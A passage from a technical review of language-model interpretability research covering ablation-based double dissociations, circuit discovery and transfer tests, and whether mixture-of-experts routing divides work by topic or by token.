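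The replacement seems to matter less for attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The losses, in per cent, were similar with zeros and means:

| Ablation | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics heads, zero | 40.6 | 60.2 | 1.0 |
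| Five mathematics heads, mean | 36.3 | 55.4 | 1.0 |

Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and didn't lower the arithmetic score at all. The effect may be small partly because zeroing a head removes only that head's contribution to the running state, whereas zeroing a coordinate of the running state removes what every component has added to it. These results are strong evidence that a few heads matter much more for mathematics than for general tasks. A double dissociation would also require a set of heads whose removal harms some other ability and spares mathematics.

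Ablation methods that cause similar amounts of damage can also cause different kinds of damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) zeroed weights instead of activations, then repeated the experiment with three kinds of mean as the replacement. Compared with zeroing, the size of the disruption typically changed by a factor of only 1.02 with the mean of the whole matrix, about 1.17 with row means and about 1.55 with column means. The researchers also compared the text generated after damage to one type of attention weight with the text generated after damage to feed-forward weights. The pattern of differences had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the zeroing result when they used the matrix mean, but only 0.38 with row means and 0.40 with column means. A double dissociation depends on this kind of difference, so it needs checking with more than one replacement even when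 the overall damage looks stable.

### Theory-of-mind units and mathematics units

AlKhamissi and colleagues had mixed results with units for reasoning and theory of mind. Two of the researchers, Badr AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf, then worked with Jamaa and colleagues on a larger test of the same method, covering 11 language models and five vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

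The theory-of-mind contrast again used only ten stories per condition. The mathematics contrast used 100 hard sums, with numbers from 100 to 200, and 100 easy ones, with numbers from 1 to 20. Jamaa and colleagues zeroed the 1% of units with the highest $t$, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%, drawn 15 times for each model. They then tested the language models on three theory-of-mind tests and the MATH benchmark, and the vision-language models on two tests that combine images and reasoning.

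Removing the top units was not significantly worse than both controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top or the random ones.

Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active during the task and find this result surprising. But these units have large negative $t$ values, which means their values were consistently higher on easy sums than on hard ones. A unit that didn't respond to the contrast would have a $t$ near zero and be in neither set. The sign of $t$ is also a poor guide to involvement, because coordinates of the running state can be negative. A unit that goes from −2 on easy sums to −5 on hard ones is responding more strongly to hard sums, but the localizer ranks it near the bottom.

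Units with massive activations could also have ended up in the bottom set. Hard sums written out in words are longer than easy ones, so averaging over tokens dilutes a large positive first-token value more and gives the unit a negative $t$. Zeroing such a unit would then harm mathematics, but probably everything else too. Checking whether the bottom sets contain known massive-activation units would be a quick test.

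The strongest evidence against specialisation is that removing the units selected by the mathematics contrast lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind contrast. A double dissociation requires the opposite result on these tests. Jamaa and colleagues didn't report the reverse test, in which theory-of-mind units are removed before a mathematics test, but no result on it could establish a double dissociation.

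With so few stories, many of the theory-of-mind units may have been selected by chance. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics contrast had ten times as many examples and its top units did no better against the controls. Comparing hard sums with easy ones may also be a poor way to find mathematics units. Both require addition or subtraction, so a unit essential to either operation could respond equally to both sets and never be selected.

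### Shared damage as integration

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used much more material to study theory of mind. They also asked a different question, whether models use the same units for theory of mind as for pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. They call this sharing of units functional integration. If it occurs, removing theory-of-mind units should harm both abilities.

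GPT-5 wrote 100 new items for each condition, based on materials from brain research, for a total of 1,400. One of the four collections is especially well matched. In both of its conditions, the model being tested reads the same story about two people dividing money. The question is about what a player believes in one condition and how much money the player will have in the other. The text before the question therefore can't explain a difference in activation.

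Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed up to 1% of units in 20 models. They chose the units by the absolute value of $t$, which avoids the problem with signs. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units with $t$ closest to zero. The table gives the estimated losses across all models and localizers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Tests | Loss after removing theory-of-mind units | Extra loss compared with control units |
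|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatic reasoning | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| General language | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Not given |

On the log-odds scale that such models normally use, a loss of 0.25 would lower accuracy from 70% to about 65%.

Most of this damage wasn't specific to the selected units. Subtracting the extra loss from the total suggests that removing the control units did about three quarters as much harm, even though these units responded least to the contrast. Some of them could be outliers with large, constant values, which would give them a $t$ near zero even though the model may depend on them heavily. The remaining quarter is better evidence that some units matter to theory of mind, and its interval excludes zero.

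Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret the shared harm as suggestive evidence of integration, but general damage would also harm both abilities. To distinguish these explanations, they tested whether general language ability was preserved, using BLiMP and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on these tests did not fall significantly, but the interval includes a loss of 0.25, the same as on theory of mind. They had also predicted that pragmatic reasoning would decline more than general language, but the difference of 0.17 was not significant, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.41.

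Other results make the shared part look less social. Removing the units selected with the two most effective collections harmed performance on a test of entity tracking (remembering which object is in which box) about as much as on the social tests. Many false-belief stories also involve entity tracking. Removing the units selected with the irony and deception collection, which is closest to pragmatic reasoning, did not have the predicted effect, a result Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

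The experiment shows some overlap between theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, but can't establish that the overlap is specifically social. A follow-up could select units for entity tracking using stories without people, remove them, and test whether theory-of-mind performance drops as much as before. If it does, the overlap is probably between tasks that require keeping track of objects.

### Chinese and English neurons

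Languages should be an easier case, because Chinese and English have different scripts and share few words. Wu and colleagues audited 17 models by zeroing neurons selected for one language and measuring the increase in next-token loss on 44 new sentences in each language. The selectivity of a set of neurons is the increase for its own language minus the increase for the other.

When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by estimated causal effect, the selectivity of the Chinese set ranged from 1.0 to 9.8 and was significant in every model. The effect was stable when they changed how many neurons they removed. In one example, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on a Chinese sentence by 10.7 but on an English one by only 0.5, which is hard to explain as general damage.

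The English set was significantly selective in only five models, so only those five show a double dissociation. In seven of the others the estimate was negative, meaning that removing the "English" neurons harmed Chinese more than English, but none of these negative estimates was significant.

Wu and colleagues also report that the interaction, the sum of the two selectivities, is significantly positive in all 17 models. They take this to mean that each set harms its own language more than the other, but the sum can be positive even when one selectivity is negative. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese set has a selectivity of 8.8 and the English set −4.2, for an interaction of 4.6, so the English set harms Chinese more than English. Chinese being more fragile and the Chinese set being about twice as destructive would produce the same pattern.

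The asymmetry may be due to redundancy. Most of these models probably learned from far more English than Chinese, so they may have more ways to process English than Chinese. The differences between model families fit this explanation. The seven Qwen models, which come from a Chinese company, have Chinese selectivities between 1.0 and 3.3, compared with 4.6 to 9.8 for the ten other models. The comparison is rough because the families also use different tokenizers and the loss is measured per token. If English processing is redundant, the English neurons could still have a specialised role that this test can't reveal.

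Ranking neurons by their difference in activation gave a more balanced result. Each language's set was selective in seven of the nine models tested, so at least five models must show a double dissociation. Wu and colleagues say the double dissociation is not robust because it depends so much on the ranking. The ranking based on causal importance gives the less symmetrical result, which is somewhat odd. That ranking selects neurons that matter for predicting one language even if they also matter for the other, so it may favour neurons that English and Chinese share. A ranking by difference in activation excludes neurons that are equally active for both. Subtracting a neuron's estimated effect on one language from its effect on the other might combine the advantages of both methods.

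### Which results meet the standard

The table applies the standard to the main pairs of abilities that researchers have tested or could have tested.

| Abilities and units | Double dissociation? |
|---|---|
| Language and formal reasoning, neurons chosen by attribution | Yes |
| Physical reasoning and either language or formal reasoning, neurons chosen by attribution | Yes, on average |
| Social reasoning and other domains, neurons chosen by attribution | Right direction, but not significant |
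| Chinese and English, neurons chosen by causal effect | In 5 of 17 models |
| Chinese and English, neurons chosen by difference in activation | In at least 5 of 9 models |
| Theory of mind and mathematics, units chosen by localizer | No |
| Theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, units chosen by localizer | No, as the integration view predicts |
| Language and reasoning, units chosen by localizer | Untested, because only the language units were tried on language |
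| Agreement and other grammar, units chosen by localizer | Untested, because each set was tried only on its own phenomenon |

Han and colleagues report the strongest results, because they made both of the comparisons that a double dissociation needs. They tested whether removing a domain's neurons harmed its own tasks more than other domains' tasks, and whether its tasks were harmed more by removing its own neurons than by removing other domains' neurons. Removing other domains' neurons reduced accuracy by only 0.4% on language tasks, 1.9% on formal reasoning and 4.2% on physical reasoning, in each case significantly less than removing the domain's own neurons. Accuracy on social tasks fell by 3.7%, about half as much as when social neurons were removed, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.146).

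The separation appeared in all six models, but it depends on removing few neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing the top 0.05% of neurons for a task damaged other tasks in the same domain 12.9 times as much as tasks in other domains. When the top 5% were removed, the ratio was 2.6, and tasks in other domains lost 16.6%. A localizer study that removes 1% or more of a model's units may therefore miss a dissociation that a smaller ablation would reveal, particularly if it also selects units less precisely.

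The choice of replacement matters most for the weaker domains. When Han and colleagues set neurons to their mean activations in the same model, removing physical neurons lowered performance on other physical tasks by only 1.8%, compared with 14.9% for the swap. Removing neurons from other domains lowered performance on those tasks by 0.9%. The difference is still significant, but a 1.8% loss is far smaller than the deficit of a patient who can no longer reason about objects. Other neurons may be able to do the same job, or the swap may greatly inflate the loss.

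The averages also leave it unclear whether physical and social reasoning are distinct. Removing neurons selected for other domains lowered performance on the nine social tasks by 3.7% on average. Those neurons came from 37 tasks, nine of them physical. If the physical neurons caused all of that loss, removing them would lower social performance by about 15%, nearly twice as much as removing the social neurons does. This case is extreme but plausible, since several tasks in both domains use the same two-example format. The same calculation leaves much less room for hidden overlap between the other pairs of domains. Reporting the losses for physical and social reasoning separately would show whether the two are distinct.

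## Whether different circuits perform different computations

Two sets of units can show a clear double dissociation and still perform the same computation. For example, a model could use one set of neurons to copy names and another to copy numbers. Removing either set would harm only its own task, even though both sets copy. To compare the computations, researchers trace the circuit that each task uses and test whether one task's circuit can perform the other task.

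### Finding a circuit and scoring it

The search for a circuit starts with a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted one, such as "The key on the cabinet", which changes the right answer from "are" to "is". Researchers run the model on both and save the activations. To test whether the model needs a connection between two components, they run the clean prompt again, but replace what one component sends to the other with what it sent on the corrupted prompt. If "are" becomes much less likely, that connection was carrying information about the subject. They can also put a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the connection is enough to bring back "are".

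Even a model with 410 million parameters can have about 80,000 connections between its components, so researchers automate the search for circuits. One method, ACDC, replaces the value carried by each connection in turn and cuts the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. If two connections carry the same information, ACDC may cut whichever it tests first, because the other still supplies that information, and then has to keep the second. Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG, a faster method based on attribution patching, and kept the connections with the largest estimated effects.

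Researchers then score the circuit's faithfulness. Let $m$ be the model's performance on the clean prompts, $m_\emptyset$ its performance on the corrupted ones, and $m_C$ its performance when only the circuit's connections carry clean activations. Then

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\emptyset}{m-m_\emptyset}$$

For the prompt about keys, performance is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. If this is 0.80 on the clean prompt, −0.60 on the corrupted one and 0.59 with the circuit, the circuit recovers 1.19 of the 1.40 difference between the two prompts. Its faithfulness is therefore 1.19/1.40, or 0.85, the minimum that Hanna and colleagues required. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out connections that work against the right answer. A transfer test uses the same formula, but takes the circuit from one task and the prompts from another.

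### Why overlap and transfer can disagree

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to calculate the Jaccard index of their connections. The index counts every connection equally, however much it matters. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 90, which gives an index of 0.82. If the second circuit's other ten connections include the only route by which its task's answer reaches the final layer, the first circuit will fail at that task. Two circuits can also overlap little and still do each other's tasks, if the model has several routes for the same information and the search happens to keep different ones.

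Differences in size also limit how much two circuits can overlap. Hanna and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and their largest circuit contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit included all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.24.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits that overlap substantially but don't transfer. It compares circuits for different versions of the same task, such as working out that Alice gave the bottle to Bob when the prompt uses names and when it uses letters. In seven cases, each circuit did significantly worse on the other version than that version's own circuit did, although the two overlapped by 0.30 to 0.48. Circuits from separate halves of the same prompts overlapped by 0.58, and random sets of the same size by 0.026. No pair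 of arithmetic prompts showed a significant drop in both directions. The seven cases suggest that a change of prompt can change the computation within what researchers would call one task, although a significant drop doesn't mean that a circuit stopped working altogether.

### One copying task, 75 circuits

Token frequency affects activations, so it might also affect which circuit a search finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a task that stays the same whatever the words mean. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model should predict the sixth word. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the second copy of the first five, so the model has no pattern to continue.

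In four conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues drew all the words in a prompt from a single frequency band, based on how often words appear in the models' training data. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They used only lowercase words and gave the bands the same distribution of word lengths. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits. They kept each model's pruning threshold the same across conditions.

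| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. But the circuits did almost as well on other bands as on their own, so comparing only their structure could easily mislead a researcher into thinking that the models process rare and common words differently.

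The averages hide a weakness in the largest model, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The circuits from the more common bands, which are smaller, therefore lack something needed to process rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, which is plausible because the larger circuits handle both kinds of word well.

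They also looked for a core shared across conditions. Connections present in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Adding those present in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. This majority core still varied somewhat between bands, with an overlap of 0.656 in the largest model.

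In another test, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. The additions helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. However, the reported gains equal the gap between the common connections and the full circuit. In the largest model, for example, the gain is 0.756 and the gap is 0.76. They also report that connections found in only one condition add almost nothing. The most likely explanation is that the test added everything outside the common set, including connections that several bands share. If so, the test is mainly another way of measuring how well whole circuits transfer.

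Much of the structural variation seems to be noise from the search. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts used to find the others. Changing the search method altered the circuits more than changing the band did. EAP-IG circuits overlapped with ACDC circuits of the same size by only 0.28 to 0.60, though they did the task badly at that size.

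The shared connections are also a plausible mechanism for copying. Some attention heads record, at each position, which token came just before. Later heads, called induction heads, find the position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token and copy the token at that position. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended in this way belonged to the core shared by all conditions.

The models reached their final prediction later for low-frequency words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for high-frequency words (61% to 72%). A statistic recorded in a late-middle layer could therefore differ between the two groups of words even though their circuits are largely interchangeable.

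A smaller test of prompt length gave a similar result. In the 160-million-parameter model, Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten words between the two copies of the pattern. The circuits for short and long prompts overlapped by 0.539. The short-prompt circuit scored 82.7% on short prompts and 80.4% on long ones, so changing the length also changed the circuit's structure much more than its function.

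### Whether the test could have found a difference

Good transfer is only informative if the method would have detected different computations. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt indicated which rule applied. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training.

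Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads from the later layers harmed copying but spared the memorised rule, while removing feed-forward networks did the reverse. Before the circuit search began, this double dissociation had established that the rules used different parts of the model.

In those six models, repeated circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and each scored only about 58% on the other rule's prompts, where guessing between the two rules' answers gives 50%. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other at all. The method can therefore detect a large difference between computations, but the difference between copying with attention and recalling with feed-forward networks is about as large as a transformer allows. The computations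 for rare and common words might differ much more subtly.

For the original task, the researchers estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. They attribute it to using corrupted activations as replacements, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead.

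This explanation isn't convincing for the three largest models. Zeroing reduced their accuracy to almost nothing, which left little room for any advantage. With mean activations instead of zeros, the estimated advantage in these models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but not statistically significant. A small real difference between bands therefore remains possible. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, the advantage was 0.2 to 1.9 points and significant in only one model.

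Some ways of scoring circuits can hide differences between them. Many studies score whole components, so if any of a head's connections is in the circuit, the head's entire output is left uncorrupted. For the connections common to all conditions in the largest model, scoring this way raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. Across the five models, it inflated accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Two circuits with the same components but different connections get identical scores under this method, so a transfer test can't distinguish them.

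Scoring individual connections still misses finer specialisation. ACDC keeps or cuts a connection at all token positions together. If rare words used a connection at one position and common words used it at another, the circuits would still transfer. A head could also send different information through the same connection, so ACDC would not detect specialised directions like those Saha and colleagues looked for.

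Bayat Makou and colleagues addressed part of this question by swapping the running state at the last token between bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model. The state in those layers may mostly represent the answer, in which case the swaps provide little evidence about how the model computed it.

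### Formal and functional language tasks

The frequency experiments kept the task the same, but Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five were formal tasks, which tested the form of language, including agreement and making plurals of invented words such as "trult". The other five were functional tasks, which required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation, such as which object is in which box. For each task and model, they used 500 examples to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

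| Pairs of tasks | Median overlap | Median transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

The median overlap across all pairs of tasks was 0.11, but two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, had an overlap of 0.43. The low overlaps are therefore unlikely to come entirely from noise in the search and suggest that most tasks use substantially different connections.

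The transfer scores also support the specialisation view. Circuits did better on tasks from their own group, and a clustering algorithm that used only these scores placed the five formal tasks together. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with circuits of whole components and with circuits of individual neurons, and the division became clearer. They consider transfer a better measure of similarity than overlap because it gives more weight to the most important connections.

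But these results don't reveal a single system for language. Formal circuits overlapped with each other only slightly more than with functional ones. Even within the formal group, a typical circuit recovered just 11% of normal performance on another task.

Every circuit included every feed-forward network, and the connections that all circuits shared ran through the whole depth of the model. Excluding these shared parts at least halved the size of each circuit but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Reading English doesn't seem to explain the remaining overlap either, because in Llama-3-8B, circuits for symbolic arithmetic and for repeating random tokens had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

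The confound view can also explain part of the grouping. Several of the functional prompts list people or objects, while the formal prompts are mostly short sentences. Several formal tasks also involve choosing between two forms of a word, such as "trult" and "trults". Hanna and colleagues didn't match the prompts for length or format, and similar formats could help circuits transfer within a group.

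Low transfer scores can also exaggerate the difference between two computations. Suppose the agreement circuit runs on "France, whose capital," while the rest of the model carries activations from the same prompt with "Italy" in place of "France". If the circuit lacks the connections that carry the country's name, the model will probably answer "Rome", even if the later steps of the two tasks are identical.

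### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Researchers can also transfer the activations of a few attention heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* to compare posing a task as an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with posing the same task through examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

Some attention heads produce output that, when converted directly into words, describes the task. One such head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced "cities" for prompts about capitals, whether they used instructions or examples, and "companies" for questions about who makes a product. Averaged over 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. The threshold for including a head was low: only one of its top ten words had to describe the task, on at least 10% of the prompts.

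The patching results are stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations over many prompts, scaled them up and inserted them into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that another set of heads known to represent tasks differs between instructions and examples.

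The evidence can support both functional specialisation and prompt confounds. Two very different prompt formats engage many of the same attention heads, and the heads' outputs were stronger on prompts that the model answered correctly. Two prompts can therefore produce different activations because one engages the same mechanism more strongly. But the outputs are also specific to the task, even when a single head is used for several tasks. This specialisation is in the heads' outputs, so a list of active heads could miss it.

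In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found that attention heads can look specialised for a computation without transferring it to another prompt. Quirke tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time problems, but by at most 0.486 on other kinds. A classifier could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the most important head's activations on the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

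Quirke then patched this head's activations from a problem that added time into a target problem that subtracted it. This raised the log-probability of the addition problem's answer by 1.209, but activations from another problem that required the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. The patch therefore transferred something general about the prompts rather than the addition operation. The head is also in the first layer, where heads can only combine information about individual tokens, so it was unlikely to perform a complete operation.

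None of the heads that Quirke put through the full test passed. The test covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with only 25 problems of each type. It may also have been too hard, because the failed transfers had to override an explicit request in the prompt. In a separate check on Qwen, Quirke inserted an activation pattern already known to represent a task. Success rose from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The heads that failed the test may therefore still carry information about the operation.

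This may explain why Yang and colleagues had more success, since most of their patches went into prompts that didn't specify a task. They did override the prompt in one experiment, where moderately boosting heads associated with Python made the model write Python 90% of the time on problems that called for JavaScript. A stronger boost made it repeat the word "Python". Quirke moved the heads' activations without boosting them, which could also have weakened the transfers.

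### From activation differences to transfer tests

A transfer test can help show whether an activation difference comes from different circuits or different prompts, because it keeps the circuit fixed and changes the prompts. If each task's circuit performs the other task nearly as well as its own, the activation difference is no longer a reason to think that the tasks need separate circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues could draw this conclusion about rare and common words, within the limits of what their test could detect. Comparing average activations could not have supported it.

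Failed transfers are harder to interpret than successful ones, because the circuit may perform a different computation or may only block information that the new task needs. Researchers therefore need to compare the failure with transfer between circuits found in repeated searches on the same task, and to test transfer in both directions. Even a successful transfer shows only that a circuit can do a task, because a model with several routes to the answer may normally use another one.

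The method also works only for tasks that have a clean prompt, a closely matched corrupted prompt, and an answer that researchers can score, usually a single token. The prompt "Explain photosynthesis" has no single correct next token and no obvious corrupted version. Researchers have therefore mostly applied transfer tests to narrow tasks such as agreement, copying and short sums, while many of the disputed activation differences are between broad categories such as mathematics, code and stories.

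## Whether mixture-of-experts models divide work by topic or by token

Circuits are hard to trace for categories as broad as mathematics or fiction, but in a mixture-of-experts model such as Switch Transformer, researchers can count how often each expert is used. The experts are separate feed-forward networks within a layer, and each token uses only one or a few of them. Training determines what each expert does, and developers don't usually assign them subjects.

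### Counting where tokens go

A small component called the router chooses the experts. It multiplies the token's state $x$ by a set of weights for each expert, keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and converts their scores into routing weights $g_e(x)$. The layer then adds this to the running state:

$$\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_e(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

Mixtral 8x7B, the model that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mixtral of Experts*, has 32 layers with eight experts each, and each layer uses two of its experts per token. Each token therefore uses only 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters.

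Routing counts avoid some of the problems with activation statistics. The experts are built-in modules, so nobody has to decide which neurons belong together. Every token gets the same number of experts, so a longer prompt doesn't automatically raise an expert's share. The experts could still divide text by topic, by token or by something else.

The mix of tokens can still mislead. Suppose an expert receives 30% of digit tokens and 5% of all other tokens, whatever the text is about. A text with 40% digits sends it 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15% of its tokens, while a text with 2% digits sends it 5.5%. The expert looks like a mathematics specialist, although the routing rule ignores topic. A router that recognised arithmetic texts and ignored digits could produce the same totals:

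| Share of tokens sent to the expert | Token rule | Topic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in arithmetic | 30% | 15% |
| Other tokens in arithmetic | 5% | 15% |
| Digits in stories | 30% | 5.5% |
| Other tokens in stories | 5% | 5.5% |
| All tokens in arithmetic | 15% | 15% |
| All tokens in stories | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Comparing how the router handles the same token in stories and in sums shows whether it routes by token alone. If it does, a "7" is as likely to reach a given expert from a story as from a sum. If the likelihoods differ, the router must be using context, but that context could be the format, the neighbouring words or the likely next token rather than the topic.

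### The analyses of 2024

Jiang and colleagues counted the tokens that each Mixtral expert received from different parts of the Pile, a large text collection. Tokens from arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were distributed very similarly across the experts. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and the difference was slight. Syntax seemed to matter more, since the indentation in Python code always went to the same experts.

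In a middle layer, consecutive tokens also had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Since consecutive tokens are usually different, this suggests that context may have some influence on which expert is chosen.

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that mixture-of-experts models divide work by token. Its model has 32 experts per mixture-of-experts layer, and most of them showed little preference for any domain. But individual tokens went overwhelmingly to a few experts, even the fragment "ed", which can end many different words. Expert 21 received a lot of mathematics and code, apparently because it often received "=" and line breaks, which are common in both. This is a real instance of the digit example. However, the plots combine all the contexts in which a token appears, so if "ed" usually goes to one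 of three experts, topic could still influence which one.

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found much more domain specialisation in a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. If routing were even, each expert would receive 12.5% of tokens, but one expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from arXiv. Tokens from general web text were spread much more evenly across the experts. Web text also contains commas and "the", so routing by token identity alone can't easily explain that expert's share of arXiv tokens.

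Elsewhere in the model, vocabulary and domain were harder to separate. One expert in layer 7 was the first choice for 91% of occurrences of "brother" and 78% of "daughter", and was also among the three most active experts on books. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that vocabulary and domain specialisation are closely linked, because domains differ in vocabulary. They also found that routing in later layers depends more on the predicted next token than on the input token. A same-token comparison can therefore show a difference only because different words are likely to come next.

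By the same measure, Mixtral spread tokens almost evenly across its experts in every domain. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that its experts all started as copies of one network from an ordinary model, which may have limited how different they became.

### The same word in another context

In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, and in others it has different senses. They asked three models to define the word in each sentence and counted the experts that each model used for both sentences. To compare models with different numbers of experts, they rescaled the count so that 0 means chance and 1 means complete overlap.

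Overlap was lower when the senses differed, with $t$ = 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 11.1 for Mixtral 8x22B and 7.8 for Mixtral 8x7B. If half the pairs had matching senses and half had different ones, Cohen's d would be about 0.5 to 0.8. Even Mixtral therefore routes the same word differently depending on context. But two sentences about river banks probably also share more of their other words than a sentence about rivers and one about loans do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that routing doesn't depend on the token alone, but weaker evidence that the router responds to meaning.

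The difference was largest in the middle layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, saw a related pattern when they put "apple" in an everyday context and a coding context. The two occurrences used mostly the same experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b but shared fewer in later layers. They explain that a router is a linear map, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. Early states mostly reflect the token itself, and attention gradually adds context.

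They attribute the contrary result in *OpenMoE* to insufficient training. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) suggests instead that Xue and colleagues missed the effect by not separating layers. In its test, the experts chosen for different tokens after the same opening text overlapped more in layer 14 (Jaccard index of about 0.22) than in the first layer (about 0.09). But Xue and colleagues report no significant differences between layers, so this can't easily explain the disagreement.

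*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that 86% of the experts for "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one. This figure is for one word in a model with 1,024 experts per layer, and it means little without knowing how much the experts for the word differ between two sentences about rivers.

*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) instead held the output token fixed, comparing the experts a Qwen model used when producing the marker that ends its answer to a mathematics problem. For ten random problems, the routes clustered by problem, and less than 5% of near neighbours came from a different problem. The token being produced can't explain this because it was always the same, although the text just before it could. All ten problems were mathematical, so the router was responding to something much narrower than topic.

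### The same tokens across domains

The broadest same-token comparison is by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They gave six models nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All the subjects except code appeared both as multiple-choice questions and as text-generation tasks. For each group, they scored every neuron $i$ in every expert $e$ by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

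$$I_i=\|v_i\|\sqrt{\sum_t \big(g_e(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $v_i$ is its output vector, and $g_e(t)$ is zero when the router doesn't choose the expert. They kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%.

A second analysis controlled for vocabulary by using only tokens that occurred in every sample. If the mix of tokens had caused the gap between within-group and between-group overlap, the gap should have almost disappeared. In OLMoE, overlap between groups doubled from 24% to 48%, so vocabulary matters, but overlap within groups also rose, from 74% to 86%. Across the six models, the gap kept 74% to 91% of its original size.

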